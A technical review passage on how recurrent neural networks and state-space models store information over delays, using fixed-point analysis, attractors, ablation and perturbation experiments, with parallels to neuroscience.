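A linear network has one set of modes and eigenvalues, because the same matrix acts on every state. In a nonlinear network, a small disturbance may fade around one state and grow around another, so an analyst has to choose where to calculate eigenvalues. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) proposed using the states where the network's activity stops or nearly stops changing. A network that holds a cue through a long delay often stays near such states, although the 20-unit chain shows that it doesn't have to.

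### Finding where a network stops

The method starts from a function F(h), which gives the speed and direction in which the network moves from any state h. For a network that runs in steps, F(h) is the next state minus the current one. The analyst keeps the input constant, usually at the blank input of the delay. If F(h) = 0, then h is a fixed point, and the network stays there until the input changes. Sussillo and Barak define

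q(h) = ½·|F(h)|²

which is zero at fixed points and positive everywhere else. A standard minimisation routine then adjusts h, but not the weights, to make q as small as possible. Different starting states can lead to different minima, so the analyst repeats the search from many states that the network visited while performing its task.

A search may reach a fixed point, where q is zero to within numerical precision, or stop at a local minimum of q where the network still moves slowly. The analyst can also end a search once q falls below a chosen cutoff, and so collect slow points that aren't minima.

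The last step is to linearise the network at each of these points. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes how a small change in each unit alters the motion of every unit. If one of its eigenvalues has a negative real part, a disturbance along that mode fades, and if the real part is positive, the disturbance grows. An eigenvalue near zero means that the disturbance persists. (These are eigenvalues of F. An update that multiplies a mode by 0.95 per step has an eigenvalue of −0.05 in this convention.)

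For example, suppose a single unit's next value is tanh(1.5·h). Its fixed points are 0, 0.859 and −0.859. If we run the unit from 0.2, it rises to 0.859, but if we minimise q from 0.2, we reach 0. The eigenvalue is −0.61 at the two outer points, which are stable, and +0.5 at 0, which is unstable. Running the network alone would therefore miss the unstable point, which separates the starting values that end up positive from those that end up negative.

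In larger networks, such a dividing point is usually a saddle, which attracts the state along some directions and repels it along others. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three independent bits, each of which a brief input pulse could set to +1 or −1. Searches from 600 states found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions and no obvious function. To check that the network uses the saddles to switch between memories, Sussillo and Barak gradually increased the strength of one pulse. As they did, the state passed closer to a saddle and then crossed over to the other memory.

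### Four kinds of structure

A point attractor is a stable fixed point, like the bottom of a bowl to which a marble returns after a small push. Two point attractors can store one bit as long as no disturbance moves the state from one bowl to the other.

A line attractor is a continuous row of fixed points, like a level gutter. The marble rolls to the floor of the gutter and stays wherever it landed along the gutter's length, so its position can store a graded value. If the gutter closes into a circle, it forms a ring attractor, which can store a direction. Line and ring attractors are both continuous attractors.

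A limit cycle is a closed loop that the state travels round indefinitely. If a small disturbance pushes the state off a stable limit cycle, the state returns to the loop. The network can store information in which loop the state follows or in its position on that loop.

In a slow region, the network's state drifts so slowly that it hardly changes before the go signal. Sussillo and Barak found a region of this kind in a 100-unit network trained to output the average of the last two input pulses. The trained network had a sheet of slow points with only two exact fixed points, whereas storing two numbers exactly would require a flat sheet of fixed points. At every slow point, two eigenvalues were close to zero and the other modes decayed quickly. A trial lasted about 30 seconds of simulated time, but Sussillo and Barak had to run the network for 1,000 seconds to trace the drift along the sheet.

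They also tested how well the linear descriptions fit by replacing the network with a series of linear ones, each calculated at the slow point closest to the current state. The linear networks reproduced how the original stores a new pulse (mean squared error 0.0067) much better than how it moves the previous pulse into the place of the older one (0.074).

### Mechanisms in large sets of trained networks

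In *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021) trained 1,524 networks to store each of two successive stimuli for later use. They stopped each trial at the end of the delay and let the network run on without input.

| Mechanism | Networks | Activity if the network keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fixed point | 703 | stays where it was |
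| Indirect fixed point | 534 | moves to a different fixed point, whatever the stimulus was |
| Limit cycle | 182 | approaches a repeating cycle |
| Mixed | 105 | approaches a fixed point or a cycle, depending on the stimulus |

The direct networks store each memory at a point attractor. The indirect network that Ghazizadeh and Ching examined closely had a single stable fixed point, which represented neither a memory nor an answer. Many of the eigenvalues at that point were close to zero, so activity approached it slowly, along paths that preserved information about the stimulus. Units that peaked at similar times were also more strongly connected, much like neighbours in a chain.

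The direct networks still worked when the delay was five times its trained length. The indirect networks worked at up to twice the trained length, then gradually lost the memory as the delay grew. But when Ghazizadeh and Ching added noise to the first stimulus, even modest disturbances made the direct networks fail, because the noise pushed the state towards the wrong attractor. The indirect and limit-cycle networks were far more robust. Because the noise affected only the stimulus, this experiment tests whether a network stores the right item, but not whether it can protect that item from noise during the delay.

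The counts in the table depend on the settings that Ghazizadeh and Ching tried. Strong initial feedback from the outputs favoured direct fixed points, while weaker feedback led only to indirect fixed points and limit cycles. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) traces several distinct solutions of a network with only two neurons back to its initial connections.

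Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained about 80,000 networks on delayed cue discrimination, essentially the left-or-right task with a delay. Most of the details below come from their preprint, which covered more than 35,000 networks. They found two main mechanisms. In one, the network's state moved slowly along a line or curve of slow points until it was time to respond. In the other, the state travelled round a limit cycle and reached the response at the right moment, although nothing in the task was periodic.

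Slow points and limit cycles can produce the same activity during a trial. After the trial, a network with slow points settles into steady activity, while one with a limit cycle repeats the same sequence. Recordings that end with the trial are therefore not always enough to distinguish the two mechanisms.

Longer delays led to more limit cycles, and so did higher learning rates (larger weight updates during training), until the rates were too high for the networks to learn the task. Kurtkaya and colleagues explain this with two simple models, in which doubling the delay lowers the highest workable learning rate by a factor of 16 to 32 for slow points, but only 4 to 8 for a limit cycle. In the trained networks, the measured exponent was 2.4, which means the highest workable rate fell about fivefold when the delay doubled. A network can also change mechanism as it learns. One network first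 formed a line of slow points, which curved and then became a limit cycle.

Kurtkaya and colleagues also added a short period after the response in which the output had to return to zero. The networks then learned almost only limit cycles, probably because a network with slow points tends to settle in a state that still produces the response, whereas a cycle moves the network out of that state again. The delay hadn't changed, so the mechanism also depends on what the network must do after responding, and we can't infer from the mechanism alone what holding a cue requires.

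The type of mechanism doesn't show what the network stores either. In *The Cue or not the Cue?*, networks trained on the same kind of task with only binary cues were then given cues of intermediate strength. For all the learned mechanisms, linear probes could reconstruct the exact cue strength from activity during the delay. A network may therefore carry much more than one bit through the delay even when its task needs only one.

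### Slowness without a fixed point

Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, explain how a network can pause where it has no fixed point. They reduce the motion near such a place to one variable κ, which changes at the rate

dκ/dt = r + κ²

If r is negative, there are two fixed points, one stable and one unstable. They merge when r reaches zero and disappear when r is positive. But if r is only slightly above zero, κ still moves very slowly near 0. This slowness is called the ghost of the fixed points. Starting from κ = 0, the state takes π/(2√r) to escape, which is about 16 time units for r = 0.01 and 157 for r = 0.0001. To make the delay ten times longer, training has to make r a hundred times smaller.

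This makes long delays hard to learn. The best value of r lies very close to zero, and an update that is slightly too large can make r negative. A stable fixed point then appears, and the state never reaches the response. If the output is a sharp on-or-off decision, a small change in r no longer affects the output, so the training signal disappears. Dinc and colleagues found that less sharp outputs and more trainable dimensions in the connection matrix made learning more stable. Several of them also worked on the study of slow points and limit cycles, so the two sets of results aren't independent.

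Ghosts also show that eigenvalues alone don't determine how long a memory lasts. At a local minimum of speed that isn't a fixed point, the Jacobian always has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. Under the formula for time constants, this implies a memory that never fades, but with r = 0.01 the state leaves after 16 time units. An analyst therefore has to report both the eigenvalues and the network's speed at each slow point.

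A ghost can delay a response without storing a cue. Dinc and colleagues' definition requires the surrounding states to converge onto a single slow path, which tends to erase the differences between those states. To remember whether a cue was left or right, a network needs additional structure, such as a separate slow path for each cue.

### Small changes in the weights

Line and ring attractors need an eigenvalue of exactly zero at every point along the line or ring, and almost any change in the weights makes it slightly positive or negative. Neuroscientists call this the fine-tuning problem. Since synapses change constantly, the problem seems to rule out continuous attractors as an explanation of memory in brains. Noisy training updates make an exact continuous attractor just as unlikely in an artificial network.

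Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate the problem with two units that inhibit each other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + [1 − x₂]₊, dx₂/dt = −x₂ + [1 − x₁]₊

The brackets with a plus sign replace negative numbers with zero. Every state with x₁ + x₂ = 1 and neither value below zero is a fixed point, so the network can hold (0.6, 0.4) or (0.3, 0.7) equally well. The eigenvalues along this line are 0 and −2.

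If the strength of the inhibition falls from 1 to 0.99, the zero eigenvalue becomes −0.01, and every state drifts towards a single point where the two units are equal. If the strength rises to 1.01, the eigenvalue becomes +0.01, and almost every state drifts until one unit is at 1 and the other at 0. Both changes remove the line of fixed points, but the drift is slow. After 10 time units, a stored difference of 0.2 between the units is still about 0.18 with the weaker inhibition or 0.22 with the stronger. It takes about 300 time units to shrink to 0.01 or grow to nearly 1.

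Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem about dynamical systems to show that this gradual loss is typical. The theorem applies if the continuous attractor is bounded, the equations are smooth enough, and states approach the attractor much faster than they move along it. After a small enough change in the equations, a nearby set of states with the same shape remains. This set still attracts the states around it, and the network moves only slowly along it. The average error after time t is at most t times the highest speed on the set. In the two-unit example with inhibition of 0.99, this limit is about 0.07 after 10 time units, and the actual average is about 0.03.

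Sussillo and Barak had seen the same behaviour when they added small random changes to the weights of their moving-average network. The sheet of slow points stayed in roughly the same place, but the network moved faster along it and its output drifted. The mean squared error still averaged less than 0.01.

Ságodi and colleagues also trained networks with several architectures, including LSTMs and GRUs, to remember a direction or to track one as it changed. All the solutions contained a ring-shaped slow region. In most, the ring consisted of alternating stable points and saddles, while a few had limit cycles instead. On the task of tracking a direction, the speed along the ring limited the error over the trained length of 256 steps. Over much longer times, the number of stable points mattered more. With eight evenly spaced stable points, a stored direction can drift up to 22.5 degrees from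 its starting value. Two networks can therefore perform equally well on trials of the trained length but very differently on longer ones.

This answers the objection convincingly as long as the delay is short compared with the time the drift takes. It doesn't show that every good memory lies close to a continuous attractor. Ságodi and colleagues note that feedforward solutions, such as the chain, fall outside their conditions. They also added noise during training, which favours networks that return to the ring after a disturbance, and used only linear outputs, which may exclude some oscillating solutions.

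Gu, Su and colleagues (2026) are less satisfied with rings that break up into separate stable points. In *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, they built a network in which one group of units divides the input to another, so that strong overall activity reduces the drive to each unit. When the networks had to update a direction from a changing input, GRUs and LSTMs mostly formed alternating stable points and saddles. The normalised network's state moved more slowly along its ring, and its stable points were less dominant. When this network only had to remember a direction, most of its fixed points were marginal, so the state stayed almost exactly where it was put.

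In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the GRUs and LSTMs didn't learn that second task, so the normalised network's clearest result can't be compared with a gated network's. In ablations, a network that subtracted inhibition instead of dividing by it could hold a fixed direction but not follow a changing one. The study contradicts Ságodi and colleagues less than it may seem to, because they count a ring of separate stable points as an approximate continuous attractor if the drift between the points is slow. Gu and colleagues' network may drift less, but training also adjusted its units' time constants. Longer time constants slow all movement, so the slow drift could come partly from the single units.

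### Delays without a resting place

Fixed-point analysis works best when the input stays constant, since each input has its own fixed points. Sussillo and Barak suggested extending it to changing inputs, which matters for language models because every new token changes the input. A diagonal state-space layer with a constant input and retention factors below 1 has only one fixed point, and all its states decay to it. Searching for other fixed points would therefore reveal nothing that the retention factors don't already show.

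With blank input, the 20-unit chain has only one fixed point, where every unit is at zero. While the cue is in the chain, the state changes by the same large amount at every step until the cue drops out at the end. A search for slow points would therefore find the all-zero state but none of the states that hold the cue.

### The same attractors from units or connections

Even when the method finds the right attractors, it doesn't show what maintains them. An attractor is defined by the state of the whole network, and a single bistable unit can produce two stable points just as a thousand coupled units can.

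We can build two networks of 1,000 units with the same attractors. In both, each unit applies tanh to its input. In the first, that input is the sum of all the other units' values multiplied by 1.5/999. In the second, every unit, including unit 1 itself, receives only 1.5 times the value of unit 1. Both networks have two stable states, with all units at 0.859 or all at −0.859, and an unstable one with all units at zero. The two networks' eigenvalues at these points are almost identical.

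If we cut the connections between different units, the first network loses the bit in one step. In the second, unit 1 keeps it indefinitely, and the other units recover one step after we restore the connections. The memory is circuit-held in the first network and unit-held in the second. (The ratio R would be only about 0.03 in the second, because 999 of the 1,000 units fall to zero, but it would stay at that value however long the delay.)

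Line attractors have the same ambiguity. If we cut the connections in Ságodi and colleagues' two-unit example, both units go to 1 and the stored value is lost. But two uncoupled units, one that never decays and one that decays at rate 2, also form a line attractor, with eigenvalues 0 and −2.

The individual entries of the Jacobian contain information that its eigenvalues don't, and an analyst can use them to tell the two 1,000-unit networks apart. The growing mode at the unstable point depends entirely on the connections between units in the first network, and entirely on the diagonal entry for unit 1 in the second. Examining the entries works less well when a large cut has effects that small changes don't reveal, as with the LSTM gate that barely responds to a slight change in the unit that keeps it open.

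Finding a limit cycle is somewhat more informative. If each unit is a single number that changes smoothly in continuous time, a unit can't oscillate on its own, so at least two units must interact to produce the rhythm. Other units may merely follow them. In Kurtkaya and colleagues' networks, the leak is better evidence about what holds the memory. Their units have a time constant of 10 milliseconds, so without feedback a unit would keep less than a millionth of its value over a 150-millisecond delay. Feedback through the connection matrix must therefore preserve the cue, whether the network uses slow points or a limit cycle. However, that matrix includes self-connections as well as connections between units.

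## Removing single units and groups of units

An attractor belongs to the network as a whole, so researchers use ablation to find which units the output depends on. They replace a unit's activity with a value that carries no information about the current input, then measure how much worse the output becomes.

Zero ablation sets a unit's activity to zero, and mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over many inputs. Resample ablation uses the unit's value on another randomly chosen input, so the value is always one the unit takes in normal operation. In an LSTM, the experimenter also has to choose whether to ablate the cell state c or the output h. Setting h to zero hides the stored value from other units, although the cell may still hold it, while setting c to zero erases it.

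Experimenters can remove one unit at a time or several together. A network with 1,300 units has 844,350 possible pairs and more than 365 million sets of three, so nobody tests them all. Researchers usually choose units that share some property or that did the most damage when removed singly. Removing any ten units may do some harm, so researchers usually remove many random sets of the same size as a control. If removing the chosen set does more damage than removing 990 of 1,000 random sets, its size alone is unlikely to be the reason.

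### The number units of LSTM language models

The clearest case of a memory that depends on one or two units comes from the 2019 study of grammatical number. Lakretz and colleagues found units 776 and 988 by setting each of the 1,300 units in their English language model to zero in turn. In sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", removing unit 776, the plural unit, reduced the model's accuracy in choosing the verb form from 92% to 48%. In sentences with a singular subject and a plural second noun, removing unit 988 reduced accuracy from 87% to 54%.

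Such a unit uses its gates to store the number. At the subject, the forget gate closes and clears the cell, while the input gate opens and lets in the new value. In the singular unit, the input gate opens only for a singular subject. The input gate then closes, so the second noun can't overwrite the cell, and the forget gate stays near 1 until the verb. Just before the verb, the output gate opens, and the unit's outgoing weights favour verb forms of the right number.

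Removing either unit had little effect when the verb followed its subject directly or after one or two adverbs. When a phrase such as "openly and deliberately" separated them, removing the unit for the subject's number reduced accuracy from about 99% to about 80%, even though the phrase contained no other noun. In the easiest sentences, the model can also rely on short-range units, which switch to the number of each new noun. Removing ten of these together reduced accuracy on those sentences significantly more than removing ten random units. An experiment that used only the easiest sentences would therefore have missed the long-range units. Sentences from real text weren't a reliable test either. On one set, removing the plural unit reduced accuracy from 94% to 75%, but removing the singular unit reduced it by less than ten percentage points.

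In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment on 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. They ranked the units in each model by how much performance dropped when each was removed alone, then removed the top one, the top two and so on up to the top ten. With a plural subject and a singular noun before the verb, every model fell to chance after losing fewer than four units, and average performance across the models reached chance after two. In 19 of the 20 models, the most important unit's gates behaved much as they had in English, and in seven of those a single unit stored both singular and plural, with opposite signs. Removing three units also brought gender agreement close to chance.

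Because so few units can carry a grammatical number past other nouns, this result led to the prediction that an intact model can't carry two at once, as it must in "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters". On the inner verb ("watches"), the model did worse than chance. Human readers made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one ("knows"), but stayed above chance. This supports the ablation result with evidence from an unaltered network.

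Later experiments on other networks have found larger groups of essential units. In *Slower is Better*, Chien, Turek and colleagues (2021) trained 128-unit LSTMs to repeat ten symbols after 200 or 500 filler steps. They changed the forget gate so that a stored value fades as a power of time instead of exponentially. About a fifth of the units held their contents until recall began, while most of the others kept resetting. Accuracy fell faster when they started by removing the units that held their contents longest than when they removed units at random.

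The modified network was also less sensitive to random removal than ordinary LSTMs. Five randomly chosen units include, on average, only one of the units that hold the symbols, so robustness to random removal can result from storing the memory in a few units rather than many. Chien and colleagues attribute the greater fragility of one ordinary LSTM, whose gates were initialized for long retention, to a memory spread over many units.

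Other researchers have removed units according to their time constants, as Khajehabdollahi and colleagues did, or removed whole heads from Mamba language models.

### What the output needs and what keeps the state alive

These experiments show which units the output depends on, but not whether those units keep the information by themselves. Two linear networks of 20 units show the difference. In the first, each unit keeps 0.95 of its own value per step, and no unit affects another. In the second, each unit's next value is 0.95 times the average of all 20 units. In both networks, a left cue sets all the units to 1, a right cue leaves them at 0, and the output is their average after 20 steps.

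When intact, both networks give an output of 0.358 after a left cue. The cutting test distinguishes them completely, since R = 1 in the uncoupled network and practically zero in the coupled one. Ablation gives different results depending on its timing:

| Ablation | Signal left, uncoupled | Signal left, coupled |
|---|---|---|
| One unit at zero from the start through the readout | 95% | 34% |
| One unit at zero at the start only | 95% | 95% |
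| One unit at zero at the readout only | 95% | 95% |
| Four units at zero from the start through the readout | 80% | 0.9% |

In the uncoupled network, removing a unit removes only its own twentieth of the signal. In the coupled network, the unit also supplied a twentieth of every unit's next value, so removing it reduces the signal by 5% at every step. The experimenter sets the unit to zero 21 times, counting the start and the readout, which leaves 0.95^21, or about 34%, of the signal. If the experimenter sets the unit to zero only at the start, the other 19 units restore its activity on the next step.

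Removing one unit from the coupled network eliminates two thirds of the signal, even though that unit stored only a twentieth of it. Removing any other unit would do the same damage. A large effect from removing a single unit therefore doesn't show that the unit stored most of the signal, and it can be a sign that the circuit holds the memory. The effect also grows with the delay. After 100 steps without one unit, the coupled network has 0.6% of its signal left, while the uncoupled network still has 95%.

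A large effect can also mean that one unit holds the memory. In the second of the two 1,000-unit tanh networks described earlier, unit 1 keeps the bit and all the others copy it. Setting unit 1 to zero for a single step, at any point in the delay, permanently erases the memory. In the coupled 20-unit network, the same brief removal causes a 5% loss.

Brief removal also can't settle how a memory is held. In the 20-unit chain, the memory is circuit-held, yet setting one unit to zero for one step destroys the cue if the cue is in that unit at that step, and has no effect otherwise. An experimenter therefore has to vary the moment of removal, and even then the results may fit more than one mechanism. If a number unit stays at zero for the whole sentence, the drop in accuracy combines the loss of anything the unit stored with the loss of anything it did to preserve activity elsewhere.

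### Redundancy and compensation

A memory held by single units can also survive the loss of any one unit. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*, trained a diagonal state-space layer of 50 units to pick the longest of three stimuli separated by delays without input. The units hold complex numbers that rotate at different speeds. Because the layer is diagonal, its memory is held by single units by construction.

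Lu and colleagues removed each unit of one network in turn, testing each removal over 25,000 trials, and found that no single removal did significant damage. They then removed units cumulatively from four trained networks. When they started with the units that rotate fastest, they could remove about 20 before accuracy fell much. When they started with the slowest, accuracy dropped steeply at once. The slow units probably carry overlapping information, which would explain why the network could do without any one of them but not without several.

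In a circuit-held memory, the remaining units can also compensate for a lost one. Suppose each of 20 units multiplies the sum of all 20 values by 1.5/20 and applies tanh to the result. Like the 1,000-unit tanh networks, this network can hold one bit indefinitely, with every unit at 0.859 or every unit at −0.859. If an experimenter permanently removes one unit while the others are at 0.859, they settle at 0.827. The average over all 20 units, counting the removed one as zero, is then 91% of its original value, however long the delay. The linear coupled network has nearly the same wiring but cannot stop its losses from accumulating.

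With six units missing, the others still compensate and settle at 0.37, but with seven missing the feedback is too weak and the bit fades. Removing units one at a time would make every unit in this network look unimportant, although the network's memory depends entirely on connections. This could matter in practice, because nearly half of the networks that Ghazizadeh and Ching trained kept their memories at stable fixed points.

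The size of the effect of removing a single unit therefore can't show whether memory is kept by single units or by connections. The effect is 5% in the uncoupled network, 9% in the tanh network and 66% in the linear coupled network, but only the uncoupled network keeps its memory in single units.

### Activity that the network doesn't normally produce

Ablation can also change the output without removing much information. In the linear coupled network, suppose that the output answers "left" if the average after 20 steps is above 0.179, halfway between its normal values for the two cues. The experimenter replaces one unit's activity throughout the delay:

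| Replacement | Average after a left cue | Average after a right cue | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.358 | 0 | both |
| Zero | 0.122 | 0 | right only |
| Mean over left and right trials | 0.240 | 0.118 | both |
| Value from a trial with the other cue | 0.122 | 0.236 | neither |

Zero and mean ablation leave the same difference between left and right trials, 0.122, which is 34% of the original. But zero ablation also lowers the activity on left trials below the threshold, so the network outputs "right" on every trial. Changing the threshold would restore perfect accuracy. Replacing the value with one from the other cue removes information and also supplies evidence for the wrong answer.

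The Italian language models show a similar bias. After losing more units, every model scored below chance on sentences with a plural subject and a singular second noun, because it mostly predicted a singular verb. The correct verb in this condition is always plural, so a model with no information about number and a strong bias toward the singular would score close to zero. Accuracy of 50% therefore doesn't show that a model has lost all its information about number. Some number units are active only after plural subjects, so zero isn't a neutral value for them. Setting such a unit to zero gives it roughly the activity it would have after a singular subject.

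Mean ablation can set a unit to a value it never takes in normal running. For example, a unit that is always near +1 or −1 may have an average near zero. Resampling gives each unit a value it does normally take, but it can still combine one unit's value from a left trial with the other units' values from a right trial.

### Important units that recordings miss

Nobody can test every group of units, so many researchers first look for units whose activity seems related to the memory. In *Neural Mechanisms of Working Memory Accuracy Revealed by Recurrent Neural Networks*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained networks of 256 units to remember a location. They selected units significantly more active during the delay than before the cue, typically 150 to 200 per network. Across one set of 114 such units, the average correlation between a unit's activity and the error in the remembered location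 was 0.087, so a typical unit accounted for less than 1% of the variation in that error.

Xie and colleagues point out that such a weak correlation is expected if hundreds of units determine the response together. They also found that units with similar preferred locations tended to excite one another, which is consistent with a memory held by the circuit. An isolated unit in these networks keeps only about 80% of its value per step, so almost nothing would remain after the 75 steps of a 1.5-second delay. They describe the drift of activity as causing the network's errors, but correlations between activity and error can't establish that. They also excluded any unit that was no more active during the delay than before it, even if the memory depends on that unit.

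In the state-space layer that Lu and colleagues studied, about a fifth of the units behaved like "time cells", which peak one after another during the delay. The two units whose removal reduced accuracy most were not among them. The effects were too small to prove much, but they give no reason to assume that the units with the most striking activity matter most for accuracy.

Hawes and Nolan (2024), in *Reverse engineering recurrent network models reveals mechanisms for location memory*, report a similar mismatch in a network that had to move along a track to a hidden reward. A small group of units was important for passing on velocity information, but traditional neuroscience methods didn't identify them. These units carried a signal that updates the stored position, so they may not have stored the position themselves. Their account is also just a short conference abstract.

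### Controls of matched size and location

Random sets control for the number of units removed, but not for how much the removal changes the network's activity. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, controlled for the size and location of the change. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine Mamba blocks, which read parts of an image as a sequence, with attention blocks. Kousar and Zia removed whole blocks, and the task has no delay, so their study is mainly useful as a check on the method.

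They replaced a block's output with its average, which changes the activity passed on to later blocks. As a control, they shuffled this change across channels, so that it kept its size and entered at the same place but no longer corresponded to what the block computed. If the shuffled change does as much damage as the original change, the damage from the original doesn't show that the block's particular content was important.

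On 50,000 images, removing one of the 12 blocks in the smallest model lowered accuracy by between 0.08 and 1.13 percentage points. The shuffled changes lowered it by almost as much. Removing the block with the largest effect reduced accuracy by 1.13 points, while shuffling the change reduced it by 1.29 points on average in Kousar and Zia's tests. This block would have seemed the most important in a standard analysis, but the control suggests that the network is simply sensitive to disturbances at that point. The control can detect specific effects when they are large enough, since the effects of the real and shuffled changes differed significantly in seven of 12 blocks in one attention-only model and eight of 12 in another.

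Removing any one MambaVision block did little damage, so the part of the damage specific to the block's content could only be small. Relative to the total damage, that part was about as large as in one of the attention-only models. Kousar and Zia therefore don't conclude that the blocks' content is unimportant. The number of shuffles also mattered. In the largest MambaVision model, three blocks seemed to have specific effects after one shuffle, but none of these effects was significant after ten.

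Removing all six Mamba blocks from the smallest model together lowered performance by 3.9 points, 3.7 times the sum of the drops from removing each block alone. Removing all six attention blocks lowered it by 20.6 points, seven times the sum. Changes that add up across blocks could explain part of this, so Kousar and Zia ran controls that applied the same shuffle to every block in a stage, which preserved the alignment between blocks. These controls lowered performance by only 1.8 points for the Mamba blocks and 7.8 for the attention blocks. The groups therefore carried information that single removals had not revealed, as the slow units did in Lu and colleagues' network.

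The same control would be useful in memory experiments, but it couldn't distinguish the two 20-unit networks. The units in each network are interchangeable, so moving the change from one unit to another does the same damage. The control tests whether the damage depends on which content is missing, so it can't determine whether units or connections preserve that content.

Kousar and Zia also found that testing one block at a time can hide the role of Mamba's input-dependent coefficients. They replaced Δ, B and C with averages from other images. Doing this in one block lowered performance by at most 0.23 points. Doing it in all the Mamba blocks, while keeping a separate average for each position in the image, caused 20% to 32% of the drop caused by removing those blocks, depending on model size.

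A test on a small Mamba language model checked that this method can detect a real dependence on the coefficients. The model read 256 random tokens twice and could predict the second copy only from what it retained of the first. The intact model predicted 19% of the repeated tokens correctly. Fixing B or C in every layer reduced this to zero, while fixing Δ at its average for each position reduced it to 2.5% and preserved almost half of the original improvement in prediction error. In this task, varying retention with the input mattered less than controlling what the model writes to its state and reads from it.

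## Changing connections, gates and stored states

Ablating a unit removes both what it stores and its influence on other units. To separate the two, an experimenter can leave the unit in place and change only its connections, its gate or its stored value.

### Cutting connections during the delay

The result of the cutting test can depend on when the cut begins. Suppose a cue sets unit 1, which keeps none of its own value and passes it to unit 2 on the next step. Unit 2 keeps 0.95 of its own value per step. A cut straight after the cue destroys the memory because the value never reaches unit 2, but a cut that starts one step later has no effect, so R = 1. Experimenters should therefore start the cut at several different steps. If the memory survives every cut that starts after a certain step, the connections delivered the information but didn't have to preserve it.

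If the memory disappears whenever the cut starts, the experimenter can replace the influences on each unit with their average across left and right trials instead of deleting them.

Freezing shows whether units can hold a memory on their own, which may not be how the network normally holds it. The unit described earlier switches on when its input rises above 0.8 and off when it falls below 0.3. If other units send it 0.9 on left trials and 0.1 on right trials, they renew the memory at every step. Freezing their input at its average of 0.5 removes that renewal, but the unit still keeps its state.

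Many experiments use the less precise method of silencing whole units. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026), researchers trained networks with wiring taken from the fly's compass circuit, which keeps track of the direction the fly is facing. Of 36 networks, 31 formed a ring of states and returned to it after a disturbance. Silencing one cell type without retraining broke the ring in 26 of those 31 networks and increased the error in the remembered heading in all 31. The memory therefore depends on those cells, but as with any ablation, silencing them doesn't show whether the cells themselves or their connections keep the memory.

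### Holding gates at fixed values

An experimenter can test whether the gates carried information about the cue by giving them the same values on every trial. But the memory could also be lost because the chosen values were unsuitable.

Fixing a gate at its average value is often a poor choice, because a single low value can erase most of the cue while barely lowering the average. This makes the memory look better than it is. Fixing the gate at its geometric mean would preserve the total retention.

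Gates can also follow a schedule that doesn't depend on what the network stores. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine random tokens and then repeat them. In their version of the GRU, a unit keeps its old value when its gate closes. In a network of 1,024 units, different units' gates closed sharply at different positions in the sequence, in the same pattern for all inputs. Each group of units whose gates closed together therefore stored the token at one position.

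This predicts that the large network would still work if it read one sequence using the gates recorded from another of the same length. If it does, single units hold the tokens once the gates are fixed, although connections may still produce the timing of the gates. In a 64-unit network, by contrast, the gates all closed gradually and together, so no group of units was reserved for one position.

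### Nudging one unit

The experimenter nudges one unit by adding a small amount to it at one step of the delay, then compares the result with an undisturbed trial. The table shows where a nudge of 0.1 to unit 1 ends up.

| Network | Effect of the nudge after 10 steps |
|---|---|
| 20 uncoupled units | 0.060 in unit 1 |
| Network B | 0.060 in unit 1, and one step later 0.057 in unit 2 |
| 20 units coupled all to all | 0.003 in every unit |
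| 20-unit chain | 0.1 in unit 11 |
| One bistable unit, tanh(1.5·h), near 0.859 | practically zero |
| 20 coupled tanh units holding one bit | practically zero |

The first four networks respond differently, but the experimenter has to watch every step to see the differences, because at exactly 10 steps network B looks like the uncoupled units. The last two both correct the nudge, one within a single unit and the other through the circuit, so correction alone doesn't show whether a unit or the circuit is responsible. A nudge that persists and spreads is also ambiguous, because if unit 1 holds a value by itself and other units copy it, they will copy the nudge too.

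Neuroscientists used this test on single neurons long before anyone applied it to trained networks like these. In *In vivo intracellular recording and perturbation of persistent activity*, Aksay, Gamkrelidze and colleagues (2001) recorded from goldfish neurons that help hold the eyes in position. After each rapid eye movement, these neurons settle at a new firing rate. They injected brief pulses of current into single neurons to imitate the input that accompanies an eye movement, but the firing rate and membrane potential changed only briefly. If a neuron stored eye position by itself, both should have stayed at their new levels.

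The result fits a memory shared by many neurons, as in the all-to-all network, where disturbing one neuron barely changes the stored value, but it doesn't identify the circuit. Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator*, point out that many line-attractor models are possible for this system, with different balances of excitation and inhibition. The result also doesn't show that single neurons in general can't hold a graded value. Egorov and colleagues (2002), in *Graded persistent activity in entorhinal cortex neurons*, found single neurons in the entorhinal cortex that could sustain graded firing alone.

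In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) tested a line attractor in the mouse hypothalamus. While a mouse watched other mice fight, some neurons showed slow, persistent activity and others responded briefly. After removing the other mice, the researchers used light to activate five of the slow neurons in two-second pulses with 20 seconds between them. The activity built up over the first three pulses, then stopped increasing, and it didn't return to its starting level between pulses. Activating five fast neurons moved the network's state only briefly. If earlier pulses had moved the state along the line, it returned to that new position, not the original one.

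A line attractor should respond this way. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* describes a similar return in female mice after brief inhibition.

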